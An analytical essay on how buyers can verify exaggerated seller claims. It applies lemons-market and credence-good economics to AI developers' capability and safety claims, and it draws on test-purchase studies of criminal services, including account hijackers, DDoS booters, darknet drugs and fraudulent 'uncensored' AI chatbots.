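# Verifying claimed capabilities when sellers benefit from exaggeration

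## Why sellers exaggerate and how buyers protect themselves

Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a trade knows more than the other about what is being sold. Usually the seller knows more. The owner of a used car has driven it for years, while the buyer gets a look under the bonnet and perhaps a short drive. That gap gives the seller a reason to exaggerate, because a buyer who can't tell a true description from a false one will pay the same for both.

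AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic know much more about their products than their buyers do. A capability claim is a developer's statement that a system can do a given task at a given level under given conditions. A safety claim is a statement that a system will not cause a given harm, or that a safeguard against the harm works. Capability claims often rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), developers have their internal test results and user data, while customers see mainly the published scores and news coverage of them, and investors' money flows towards whoever scores highest.

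Sellers can profit from overstatement, which means claiming more capability or more safety than their evidence supports. They can also benefit from understatement, which means claiming less capability than the evidence supports. Developers have tied their own release decisions to capability thresholds, and European law puts extra duties on the riskiest models, so a low score on a dangerous ability can help a developer release a model or avoid those duties.

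### The market for lemons

Suppose a genuine service is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 60 to supply, and a fake is worth 0. If buyers could tell the two apart, the genuine service would sell for between 60 and 100 and the fake would not sell. Now suppose they can't, and half the sellers are fake. A purchase is worth 50 on average, so buyers would pay at most 50. Genuine sellers would lose at least 10 on every sale, so they would leave. Once buyers noticed that only fakes remained, they would stop buying.

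If screening raises the genuine share to 80%, buyers pay up to 80 and trade resumes. Trade in this example requires a genuine share of at least 60%, because buyers pay at most 100*g* when the genuine share is *g*, and genuine sellers need at least 60. But at a price of 80, a seller whose fake passes the screen earns 80 for something worthless, so better screening also increases the reward for evading it.

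*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) works out the argument for used cars, where a "lemon" is American slang for a bad car. People who buy a new car don't know whether it is a lemon. They find out after owning it for a while, but the next buyer can't tell, so good and bad used cars have to sell at the same price. The owner of a good car can't get its full value and tends to keep it, so the cars left for sale tend to be lemons. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its account of the economics prize that Akerlof shared that year, called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

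In Akerlof's model, the market does worse with many grades of car than with two. Let quality *x* be spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car should be sold. But at any price *p*, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2, which is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer, so no car sells at any price. Akerlof concluded that dishonesty does harm beyond the money that cheated buyers lose. It also prevents honest sales, which may be the larger loss.

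A single honest seller can't do much about it. Improving its product raises the average quality that buyers expect from every seller, so competitors get most of the benefit. Honest wording doesn't help either, because anyone can copy it. A developer that skipped thorough, expensive safety testing can publish the same reassuring sentence as one that did the testing.

Imperfect screening can still help. Suppose a test passes every genuine seller and a quarter of the fakes. In the half-and-half market, 50 genuine sellers and 12.5 fakes pass out of every 100 sellers, so 80% of those who pass are genuine, which is the share that revived trade above. But in a market where only one seller in ten is genuine, 10 genuine sellers and 22.5 fakes pass the same test, so only 31% of those who pass are genuine and there is still no trade.

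In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern among human buyers. They had 330 people each make 30 decisions about whether a skin lesion looked malignant, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer alone or hand the question to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, or lemons, 15%. One group saw only the systems' names. Another also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons.

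| Lemons among the ten systems | Extra earnings with the label, per ten decisions |
|---|---|
| 3 | 36 coins |
| 6 | 24 coins |
| 9 | 8 coins (not distinguishable from chance) |

A right answer earned 30 coins, so the label was worth about one extra correct answer in ten when few of the AI systems were lemons. With the label, people picked better systems but did not use them more often.

The group without labels didn't behave like the buyers in Akerlof's model, who know the average quality and stop buying when it is too low. These participants overestimated the number of lemons when there were few, underestimated it when there were many, and kept delegating decisions even when nine out of ten systems were bad. If real customers are like this, a lemons market in AI services might keep disappointing them instead of collapsing. The experiment had a fixed price and no human sellers, so it can't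 show how sellers would respond to a label.

### Search, experience and credence goods

How much exaggeration harms buyers depends on when they learn a product's true quality. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can see before paying, from experience goods, whose quality the buyer learns through use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may never learn. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes, wine and car repairs, respectively, as examples of the three.

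Economists use "credence good" in two senses. In the first, customers can see the result but don't know what they needed. For example, a driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new gearbox. In the second, customers know what they want but can't observe whether they got it, as with organic food. Most problems with AI claims are of the second kind.

Experts do seem to exploit such gaps. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study of seven major operations, in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This is only suggestive, because doctors' families may differ from other patients in other ways. The paper also repeats the folk advice to ask the mechanic to leave the replaced part in the boot of the car. It's a good trick because it lets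 the customer see something they could not otherwise have observed.

An AI service mixes all three types. Buyers can read the price list before paying. A law firm can find out in a few weeks whether a model drafts usable contracts, provided somebody at the firm checks the drafts. As tasks get harder, capability claims become more like claims about credence goods, since a buyer who could not have done the analysis will struggle to grade it. Dave and colleagues therefore treat benchmark scores as stand-ins for qualities that customers can't assess directly.

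Even the bill can be a credence good. Providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word or a syllable. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that produces "Damascus" as two tokens. The provider could report it as four tokens and charge double, and the customer, who sees only the word, could not detect the overcharge. The paper shows that providers have an incentive to overcharge and could do so profitably, but not that any provider does.

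Safety claims are even harder for customers to judge. A year without incident is weak evidence that a safeguard would stop a determined attacker, because perhaps nobody attacked. Customers also can't tell from ordinary use whether a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a nerve agent, because ordinary customers don't ask for that kind of help.

### Rippers and the price of a stolen card

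Criminal markets are hard for buyers because a cheated customer can't go to court. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) applied Akerlof's argument to public channels on IRC, an early internet chat system, where strangers advertised stolen card numbers, bank logins and software for tricking people out of their passwords. Participants called some of the sellers rippers, meaning that they took payment and did not deliver what they had promised.

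Rippers, the sellers who cheated their buyers, could operate easily because anyone could join a channel, payments were irreversible, and a ripper whom buyers had exposed could come back under a new nickname. Honest sellers had no way to prove their honesty, since a screenshot of a bank balance is easy to alter and even a working password might already have been sold to ten other customers. In one study that Herley and Florêncio drew on, 22% of the card numbers posted on a channel failed the simple arithmetic check that every valid number passes. The channel's commands for checking whether a card was good did not work as advertised, and may have been a way for the administrator to collect other people's stolen numbers.

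Herley and Florêncio asked why stolen card numbers were offered for between $0.50 and $12 when the median fraud loss on a stolen card was $350. Part of the reason is that banks block a lot of fraud. Herley and Florêncio argued that the rest is because buyers offer less to allow for the risk of being cheated by a ripper, which works like a tax on every deal.

They suppose that banks stop 90% of fraud, so a good card number is worth $35 to a buyer. The price is $3.50, and buyers want to double their money to make the risk worthwhile. If *q* is the share of rippers, then 35(1 − *q*) = 7, and *q* is 0.8. Out of 1,000 sales, rippers collect $2,800 and the sellers of real numbers collect $700. The 80% depends heavily on the round numbers they chose for the illustration. If banks stop 95% of fraud, the same calculation gives 60%.

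This market could survive 80% fakes, when the earlier example shut down at 50%, because its goods were cheap to supply. A stolen number costs very little to a thief who can't turn it into cash, so even a few dollars is worth taking. Herley and Florêncio concluded that the goods advertised on open channels were the ones that are easy to get and hard to profit from, and that criminals with reliable partners did their business elsewhere. I think their most widely applicable point is that when a product is cheap to supply, a busy market is no sign that most of the offers are real.

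Herley and Florêncio were equally sceptical of the losses that people inferred from the adverts. The security company Symantec added up the asking prices of all the card numbers it saw and got $163 million. It then assumed a $350 fraud on each card and put their potential value at $5.3 billion. But an advert doesn't show that a card was sold, and the biggest exaggerators have the most influence on an average of unverified asking prices. Assuming that a quarter of the cards sold and that buyers doubled their money, Herley and Florêncio arrived at $82 million, which they considered high. For comparison, they cited a spam campaign of 350 million emails that brought in $2,731.88 but would have been valued at $8.75 billion if every email had been counted as a sale.

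The figure of a quarter is also an assumption. None of the studies available to them had recorded a completed sale, so nobody had measured the share of rippers or the turnover. Their argument relies on economic reasoning from prices and behaviour, and it concerns open channels of the 2000s. Later forums with stricter entry seem to have worked better. According to SecurityWeek's *Black Markets for Cybercrime a Specialized and Mature Economy*, RAND researchers estimated that about 30% of the sellers of financial data were rippers, mostly in the less carefully vetted parts of the market.

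### What buyers can do

Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the lemons problem. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not coming back. Licences certify that a doctor or a barber has reached some level of skill. Criminals can't rely on courts or licensing boards, so they use substitutes.

In escrow, a third party holds the payment until someone has checked the delivery. A seller's reputation, the record of its past dealings, deters cheating when it is worth more than the proceeds of one fraud. Buyers, researchers and investigators also make test purchases, in which they buy the good or service as ordinary customers in order to measure it.

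All of these depend on someone being able to recognise bad quality, which is difficult with credence goods. Dulleck and colleagues tested several protections in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Making sellers liable for solving the customer's problem improved results a great deal. Letting customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference, although other experiments had found that reputation does help with experience goods. I don't think this settles whether reputation works in general, because customers in the experiment knew only their own history with a seller, whereas a public feedback page pools everyone's. The experiment also used "credence goods" in the "did I need a new gearbox?" sense.

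AI customers who can't judge a developer's claims themselves can rely on a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes such evaluators from developers and their hired contractors, arguing that society needs assessments free of commercial ties. However, some evaluators take payment from the companies whose models they test, which makes the distinction less clear in practice.

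Evaluators also need to see things that customers can't. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They want auditors with deep access to confidential material to verify safety claims. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods, publish their findings without undue influence, and have the means to repeat the tests and continue them over time. Developers control access to their confidential material, so an evaluator who depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason to go easy on it, even without being asked to.

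## Turning a claim into something that can be tested

Before an evaluator asks a developer for access, or a customer pays for a trial, they need to know what result would prove the claim wrong. Many claims are worded so that no result could. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) contrasts a diamond seller who states the weight of a stone with a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". Anyone with scales can check the stone's weight, but nobody can check the doctor's claim because the doctor hasn't explained what "best" means.

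The checker first rewrites the claim so that a test could show it to be false. The checker then works out whether the seller gains from overstating or understating the capability, which affects how much to trust the claim before any test.

### Rewriting the claim

The table below restates two invented sales claims. Its details are also invented, except for the 60% threshold, which comes from a worked example in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities.

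| What to pin down | "Our model codes like a senior engineer" | "Our model poses no serious biological risk" |
|---|---|---|
| System | The version dated 1 October 2026, bought from the developer | The same version, with filters off and extra training so that it doesn't refuse |
| Task | Fix 200 bugs in private code that the developer has never seen | Answer 200 multiple-choice questions about why a virology experiment failed |
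| Score and threshold | At least 70% fixed, according to hidden tests | Below 60% |
| Elicitation | Highest reasoning setting, code editor, one attempt per bug | Highest reasoning setting, web search, the best prompt found on separate practice questions |
| Computing budget | $5 per bug | $5 per question |
| Comparison | Engineers with ten years' experience, four hours per bug | Science undergraduates, who average 60% |
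| Date of test | 2–6 November 2026 | 2–6 November 2026 |
| Refuted by | A score below 70%, or below the engineers' score | A score of 60% or more |

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. It can change a score greatly. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of fixing any bug each time it tries. With one attempt per bug, it scores 30%. If it gets five independent attempts and one success is enough, it scores 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Both scores are accurate, but a buyer who doesn't know the number of attempts can't tell which kind the seller is advertising.

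*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) sketches how such choices add up. It starts from a published score of 80.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and applies nine downgrades, such as removing tools and using an older model, to reach 9.9%. The final figure is an illustration, because only three of the nine steps rest on measurements from that benchmark, and each of those three also involved a change of model.

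The number of test items matters. A model that fixes 140 of 200 bugs scores 70%, give or take about 6 percentage points. A model that fixes 14 of 20 gets the same score, but the margin is about 20 points, which is too wide to tell a good engineer from a mediocre one. The description of the system should also include the seller's name. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

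McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what score would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether they chose that score before running the test. A tester who picks the threshold afterwards can always pick one that the model has met. The test should be at least as hard as the job if the seller claims the model can do it, but easier than the job if the seller claims it can't, because failing an easy test suggests that the model couldn't do the job either. In the biology example, a score under 60% is therefore strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, while a score above it is only weak evidence of danger and a reason for more testing.

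"No serious biological risk" also mixes two claims, that the model lacks the knowledge and that its safeguards would stop anyone from using it. The table covers only the first. Testing the second means leaving the safeguards on and paying skilled people to try to get past them. A low score with the safeguards on doesn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or refused questions it could have answered.

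*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to a leading machine-learning conference, distinguishes descriptive claims from normative ones. "The model refuses 94% of these harmful prompts" describes a result, while "The model is safe enough to release" adds a judgement about how much refusal is enough, and a reader needs to see the reasoning behind that judgement. One of the paper's examples is a report that outside testers found no increase "above threshold" in people's ability to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To assess that, a reader would need the test procedure, its scope, and the threshold with its justification. Vishwarupe and colleagues say developers almost never publish the procedure or the justification.

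A claim rewritten for testing is narrower than the original. Fixing bugs is only part of a senior engineer's job, and virology questions cover only part of biological risk. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes printing the original and restricted claims side by side so that readers can see what the evidence doesn't cover. A seller who objects that the narrow version misses the point can propose another version that could also fail a test.

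Vagueness doesn't prove bad faith. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 academic papers that tested language models, most of them written by people with no model to sell. They estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Of the papers they could read in full, only 18.4% gave the date of the test, and 1.18% disclosed every setting that applied.

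### Which way the seller gains

Developers make claims to several audiences, and those audiences reward different things.

| Audience | Typical claim | What the developer gains | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | The model can do your work | Sales | Capability too high |
| Investors | The model is ahead of its rivals | Cheaper funding | Capability too high |
| The public | The safeguards work | Trust | Safety too high |
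| Regulators and internal release boards | The model is below the danger threshold | Earlier release, fewer duties | Dangerous capability too low |
| Governments and security teams | The model is dangerously powerful | Influence, contracts, a reputation for being ahead | Often too high, but see below |
| Rivals | Silence, or modest progress | Time before they react | Capability too low |

One developer can make most of these claims about the same model in the same week. Comparing the test conditions is a useful check. If the sales page reports the best of several attempts with tools, and the safety report gives a single attempt without them, both numbers can be accurate, but each is skewed to suit its audience.

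The warning of danger is the hardest row to interpret. People usually believe an admission that goes against the speaker's interests, and a developer that calls its own product dangerous seems to be making one. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted access to the model. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) reports that the chief executive of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing". He runs a competitor and had reasons to play down the announcement, but he was right that such a warning also advertises the model. Keeping a model off general sale costs revenue, so the restriction is better evidence of sincerity than the warning itself.

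Ding's mathematical model gives a reason to expect too few warnings. In the model, a laboratory with proof of a danger can warn the people who would defend against it, but the warning also suggests to a rival that the laboratory has made progress, and the rival may speed up. The most advanced laboratories lose most from this, so they withhold warnings more often. The model is theoretical, with no data on how often this happens, and it leaves out customers, who might be impressed by a warning. It does show that a warning can hurt one developer and benefit another, so a reader has to ask what the developer in question stood to lose.

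Errors can also be predictably biased without any motive. The typical paper in Gringras and Salahshoor's sample tested a model well behind the best available at the time, so readers who take such papers as evidence about current AI will tend to underestimate it. The gap was about a third as large in papers that gave their test dates, which the two researchers otherwise had to guess. They found no sign that papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones.

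### How far a bare claim should move a reader

Suppose that 30 out of 100 developers have some capability, and all 30 claim it. Of the other 70, half are honest and say nothing, and the other 35 make the claim anyway. That makes 65 developers claiming the capability, of whom 30 are telling the truth, so the chance that any one claim is true is 30/65, or about 46%. This is higher than the 30% chance before the developer made the claim, but the claim is still more likely to be false than true.

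Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds. Before the claim, the odds that a developer has the capability are 3 to 7. Developers with the capability are twice as likely to make the claim as those without it, so the odds double to 6 to 7. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, used this likelihood ratio to define how favourable news is. News that is equally likely whatever the truth, such as a claim that every seller would make, is neutral and should change nobody's mind.

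| Developers without the capability who would claim it anyway | Chance that a claim is true |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 100% | 30% |

How credible a claim is depends partly on the seller's incentives. Advertising copy has little credibility. A developer that tells a regulator its model has crossed a danger threshold, and takes on expensive duties as a result, is much more credible, because few would say so falsely. The same statement is less credible if it also wins contracts. Rewriting a claim so that a test could prove it false should make it more credible, since fewer sellers will risk a false statement that a customer could expose in an afternoon.

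Nobody knows these percentages precisely, but rough estimates are enough to show when a test is worth running. If 90% of models with the claimed capability pass a test and 20% of models without it do, a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4.5. For the 46% claim, that raises the probability to 79%, provided that exaggerating sellers' models are no more likely to pass than other models without the capability.

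### When silence is bad news

In the example with 100 developers, a silent developer certainly lacks the capability, because everyone who has it says so. Grossman and Milgrom each worked out the general conditions under which buyers can reason this way. In Grossman's example, a box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, buyers know that the seller knows, and the seller may keep quiet but can't lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

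Economists call this process unravelling, and it works from the top down. Suppose that models' scores on a test are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay in proportion to the score they expect. If customers assumed unpublished scores were average, every developer above 50 would publish. The unpublished scores would then average 25, so everyone above 25 would publish, and so on until only a developer with a score of 0 had no reason to. Grossman showed that this applies even to a monopolist whose customers will never buy again. If it applied to AI developers, buyers could treat every missing result as a bad one.

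It depends on several premises, the first being that sellers can omit things but can't lie. That premise is reasonable for apples, which anyone can count, but much less reasonable for a test that only the developer can run or a claim too vague to be false.

Grossman warned that his result fails when disclosure is costly, so publishing must also cost next to nothing. In the example with scores from 0 to 100, suppose that publishing costs as much as 10 points would earn. Developers scoring below 20 then stay silent, because their average score is 10 and a developer scoring 20 would have the equivalent of 10 left after paying to publish. For AI developers, the costs include outside validation and removing sensitive details. Publishing can also inform rivals, and a full account of biological or hacking tests could help attackers. Developers with nothing to hide may therefore have good reasons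 for secrecy, which others can use as an excuse.

Buyers must also know that the evidence exists. Suppose that half the developers never ran the test and buyers can't tell which half. The untested models would have averaged 50, so a developer with a poor score can stay silent and be mistaken for one that never ran the test. Developers do best by hiding any score below about 41, and buyers who reason correctly will value a silent developer's model at 41 instead of 0. About 29% of the silent developers are hiding a score. The situation with AI seems similar. According to *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), developers' private evaluations may be much denser than the public record.

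Another premise is that everyone agrees which results are good. A high score for hacking attracts some customers but worries regulators, so a developer might withhold the score whether it was high or low. Buyers also have to know what to ask for and be able to understand the answers. Milgrom considered a salesman with many facts to report and a buyer who can take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. So if a developer runs 20 benchmarks and shows five, the buyer should assume that the other 15 scores are no higher than the lowest of the five. But buyers will only do this if they know about the other 15 and are suspicious. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, the people who kept delegating decisions to bad AI systems were not nearly suspicious enough.

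Developers' behaviour suggests that the premises of unravelling often fail. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 transparency index in which developers averaged 40 points out of 100, and no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. If unravelling worked, a developer with little overlap would have said so, and the others would have had to follow. They may all have something to hide, but they would also stay silent if disclosure were expensive or customers were uninterested.

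A checker can resolve some of the uncertainty by asking narrow questions, such as "Have you run this test on this version, and what did it score?" This settles what to ask, and answering yes or no to the first half takes little effort and reveals few secrets. Refusing to answer even that is a much worse sign than never mentioning the test. For details that are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing them to an independent body and publishing that body's statement. If the developer can't show its evidence to anyone, even in confidence, Vishwarupe and colleagues would let it mention the result as background but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

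## Test purchases in criminal markets

Herley and Florêncio could only infer the share of rippers from adverts and asking prices. Researchers who make test purchases get more direct evidence, because they can compare what arrives with what the seller described.

Test purchases from criminal sellers take some preparation. A seller who suspects the customer is a researcher can refuse the sale, and the purchase may itself be a crime. When a seller reports that the job was impossible, the researchers need a way to tell whether the seller tried.

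### Setting up the purchase

Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues tried to hire 27 services that offered to break into Gmail accounts (*Hack for Hire*, 2019). Most advertised in Russian and the rest in English or Chinese, at prices from $23 to $500. The researchers found the services on criminal forums, through ordinary web searches, and by asking the abuse teams of large internet companies. Google collaborated on the study.

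The researchers wrote to each service in the language of its advert, under an invented name with its own email account. If they hired a service again, they posed as a different customer so the seller would have no reason to connect the two jobs.

They also owned the accounts they asked the services to break into. Each belonged to a fictional person with an inbox of adapted real emails, a private Facebook page, and a website for a small business, a charity or a blog. The website's address had been in use for at least a year, since a new one might have looked suspicious. Every job had its own victim, so any attack on that victim had to come from the service hired for it. Google's login records and a monitoring program inside the account showed what the service had done, regardless of what the seller claimed.

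An ordinary customer does best to pay only on success, and most of the services offered those terms. The researchers also paid sellers who wanted payment upfront, even when they strongly suspected fraud, to see what those sellers would do once paid. A study that paid only on success would rarely catch sellers who take the money and deliver nothing.

Paying someone to break into an account can make the customer an accomplice. The researchers authorised access to their own accounts, with Google's written permission, and informed lawyers at their university and at Google before starting. They bought no more than they needed, to limit the money going to criminals, and kept the services' names secret to avoid advertising the competent ones.

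### Twenty-seven account hijackers

Ten of the 27 services never replied. Another 12 replied but never attacked the account. Nine of those 12 turned the job down, and some said they no longer broke into Gmail accounts, although they were still advertising it.

The remaining three were frauds. One ran a website where the customer typed in an email address and watched a progress bar. When the bar reached 100%, the seller claimed to have the password and asked for money to decrypt it, but the monitoring showed that nobody had tried to log in to the account. Another had advertised payment on delivery, then demanded full payment in advance from new customers. After the researchers paid, the seller asked for more money to get past the account's second security check, a code sent by text message. They paid again but heard nothing more, and this seller had not tried to log in either.

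Five services did attack. The researchers gave them 11 jobs in all, and five of the jobs succeeded.

| Successful job | Advertised price | Price first agreed | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service A, first job | $230 | $230 | $307 |
| Service A, third job | $460 | $460 | $460 |
| Service B, second job | $383 | $383 | $383 |
| Service C, first job | $92 | $102 | $100 |
| Service E, first job | $123 | $383–690 | $383 |

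Service E charged three times its advertised price, while Service B charged what it advertised. Some of the difference may reflect conditions the adverts left out. All the victims' accounts used text-message codes, which make a break-in harder, and one service raised its price from $307 to $690 when it discovered this. An advertised price of $123 might have been accurate for an account without these codes.

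Only A, B and E logged in to an account. C supplied a password, took a further payment to get past the text-message code, and then stopped answering. A customer picking at random from the 27 services therefore had about a one in nine chance of choosing one that could get in. That figure depends partly on how the researchers behaved, because most of the services worked by deceiving the account's owner. The researchers, playing the owner, sometimes went along with the deception and sometimes resisted to see how the service would react.

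The services were also slow to reply, sometimes taking more than a day, and most asked the customer for details about the victim that were available on the victim's website. Mirian and colleagues suspected that account hijacking was a sideline for people who made their living from other crimes. A moderator had vetted the forum accounts of all three services that got in. But the researchers checked for vetting only among the five services that attacked, so it isn't clear whether it would have kept out the three frauds.

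The purchases also helped Google estimate the size of the market. A, B and E logged in with identical software that Google could recognise in its records. Over seven months, Google found 372 accounts that the three had targeted. A later article about the study, also called *Hack for Hire*, puts this at about one in every million Google users. The figure is a minimum because it leaves out targets who did not fall for the deception.

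### Traffic and drugs by the advertised measure

A test purchase can show whether a service, such as breaking into an account, works at all. When sellers advertise an amount, it can also show how much they exaggerate. Booters, for example, are websites that flood an internet address with traffic for a fee, to knock it offline. Their operators advertise the volume of traffic in gigabits per second, and researchers can measure it by aiming the traffic at their own network.

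For *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues bought attacks from four booters, which are DDoS-for-hire services. They informed the national authorities and the network operators involved, aimed the attacks at a block of addresses with no customers on it, and were ready to cut the connection if the traffic affected anyone else. One seller offered an ordinary plan for $19.83, promising 8 to 12 gigabits per second, and a premium plan for $178.84, promising 80 to 100. The strongest attacks on ordinary plans peaked at about 7 gigabits per second. The premium plan, at nine times the price, peaked at about 20, which was roughly three times the traffic but only a quarter of the lower figure promised. The premium attack overloaded the researchers' connection, so the seller may have been able to deliver somewhat more.

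The ordinary plan came fairly close to its description, but the premium plan did not. This may be because customers can see whether a website has gone down but not how much traffic hit it. If 7 gigabits per second is enough to take the site offline, a customer who paid for 80 won't notice the shortfall.

Some booters don't deliver at all. In *Booters*, Santanna, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues (2015) found 21 of them online and bought attacks from the 14 whose payment systems worked. Three sent nothing, two sent a few data packets of the wrong kind, and nine delivered attacks that averaged between 0.006 and 5.5 gigabits per second. *Assessing the capacities of DDoS-For-Hire Services in Cybercrime Markets*, a larger comparison of 155 attacks from 21 services, also found that the attacks did not necessarily match the adverts.

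Drug sellers on cryptomarkets, hidden websites where many sellers trade for cryptocurrency, have a better record on some of their claims. Caudevilla, Ventura and colleagues (2016), in *Results of an international drug testing service for cryptomarket users*, analysed 219 samples customers sent to Energy Control, a Spanish charity that tests drugs to reduce harm. In 200 of them (91%), the main ingredient was the drug the customer had ordered. The cocaine averaged 72% purity, compared with 48% for samples from the ordinary Spanish market.

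The researchers neither chose the sellers nor saw the adverts, so these were not true test purchases. Customers who pay €50 for a laboratory test may be unusually careful about where they buy. Dealers could also have sent in their best goods to get a certificate, although weekly checks of two markets found no seller using a test result as one. A Dutch comparison, *Purity, adulteration and price of drugs bought on-line versus off-line*, found that purity differed little for most substances and that prices were mostly higher online.

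Drugs bought by police can be compared directly with what sellers promised. In *How accurate are drug cryptomarket listings*, Barratt, Coomber and colleagues (2024) obtained chemical analyses of 38 purchases that Australian police made from ten sellers in 2016 and 2017, and matched 23 of the purchases to the original adverts.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Which drug it is | Correct in 35 of 38 purchases |
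| Weight or number of pills | Within 10% in 26 of 35, more than 10% under in five, more than 10% over in four |
| Strength, where the seller gave a number | Overstated in six of six, by enough that buyers got 11% to 58% less than promised |

Sellers' descriptions of purity were no more reliable in words than in numbers. A seller who advertised "free base pure cocaine" sent cocaine that was 95% pure, while cocaine advertised as the "purest cocaine available" was between 58% and 66% pure. Rhumorbarbe, Staehli and colleagues (2016), in *Buying drugs on a Darknet market*, similarly found that the three Swiss sellers they bought from had been accurate about where they were shipping from and how they would hide the package, but not about purity. According to Barratt and colleagues, those parcels weighed slightly more than advertised.

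Customers can check a weight on kitchen scales and read a postmark, but they need a laboratory to measure purity, which is what the sellers exaggerated. Barratt and colleagues point out that most sellers have no reliable testing equipment either, so some may be repeating what their own suppliers told them rather than lying. Even so, a seller who writes "95%" without measuring it is overstating the evidence.

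One exception is a study cited by Barratt and colleagues, in which only one of nine samples of newer synthetic drugs bought from a cryptomarket contained the advertised substance.

### Criminal AI services

In 2023, criminals began selling chatbots that would supposedly write malicious software, scam emails and fake websites without refusing. For *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues searched nine underground markets and forums and found 14 such services. With approval from their university's ethics board, they asked each seller they approached for a free sample and paid only if they did not get one. They obtained nine of the 14 services, two for free and seven by buying them.

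The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took the payment and sent nothing. Other customers reported the same about WormGPT. Its cryptocurrency addresses still received $28,325 in less than two months, in amounts that matched its prices, so a seller's revenue is poor evidence that its product exists.

The researchers gave the nine services the same 31 requests, copied from screenshots in the sellers' adverts. They made each request three times and used software to score the answers. The table gives results for five services, all of which had gone offline by March 2024.

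| Service | Price | Code answers that compiled | Scam emails that were easy to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | 65% | 87% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 57% | 93% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% | 50% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 22% | 13% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% | 100% |

Lin and colleagues found no clear link between price and quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did badly even on the kinds of requests sellers had used to show off their products.

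Code that compiles may still do nothing useful. Two security professionals examined 30 programs that had compiled and got past virus scanners. Half came from these services and half from free chatbots of the same kind. The professionals judged that 26 had a malicious function, so to that extent the sellers had delivered. But when the researchers asked for attacks on two specific, publicly known software flaws, the services produced 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Sixteen of the 22 only printed or downloaded a description of the flaw. A few of the programs did work against practice software deliberately made vulnerable.

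These results concern models that have long been surpassed, so they are a poor guide to what criminals can do with AI now. The sellers' behaviour seems to have changed less. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in April that a new service called Xanthorox did not rely on existing models, and that its developers claimed to run it entirely on private infrastructure. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho's review of 2025 for the security company Trend Micro, found strong evidence that the service, which cost $300 a month, was passing customers' requests to one or more mainstream models from companies such as Google.

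After trying the service, Trend Micro considered Xanthorox more powerful than the uncensored models that anyone can download and run at home. So its customers may have got a more capable model than they would have if the seller's description had been true. But they did not get independence from the big AI companies, which can block an account once they discover the abuse. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* recommended watching such tools rather than fearing them.

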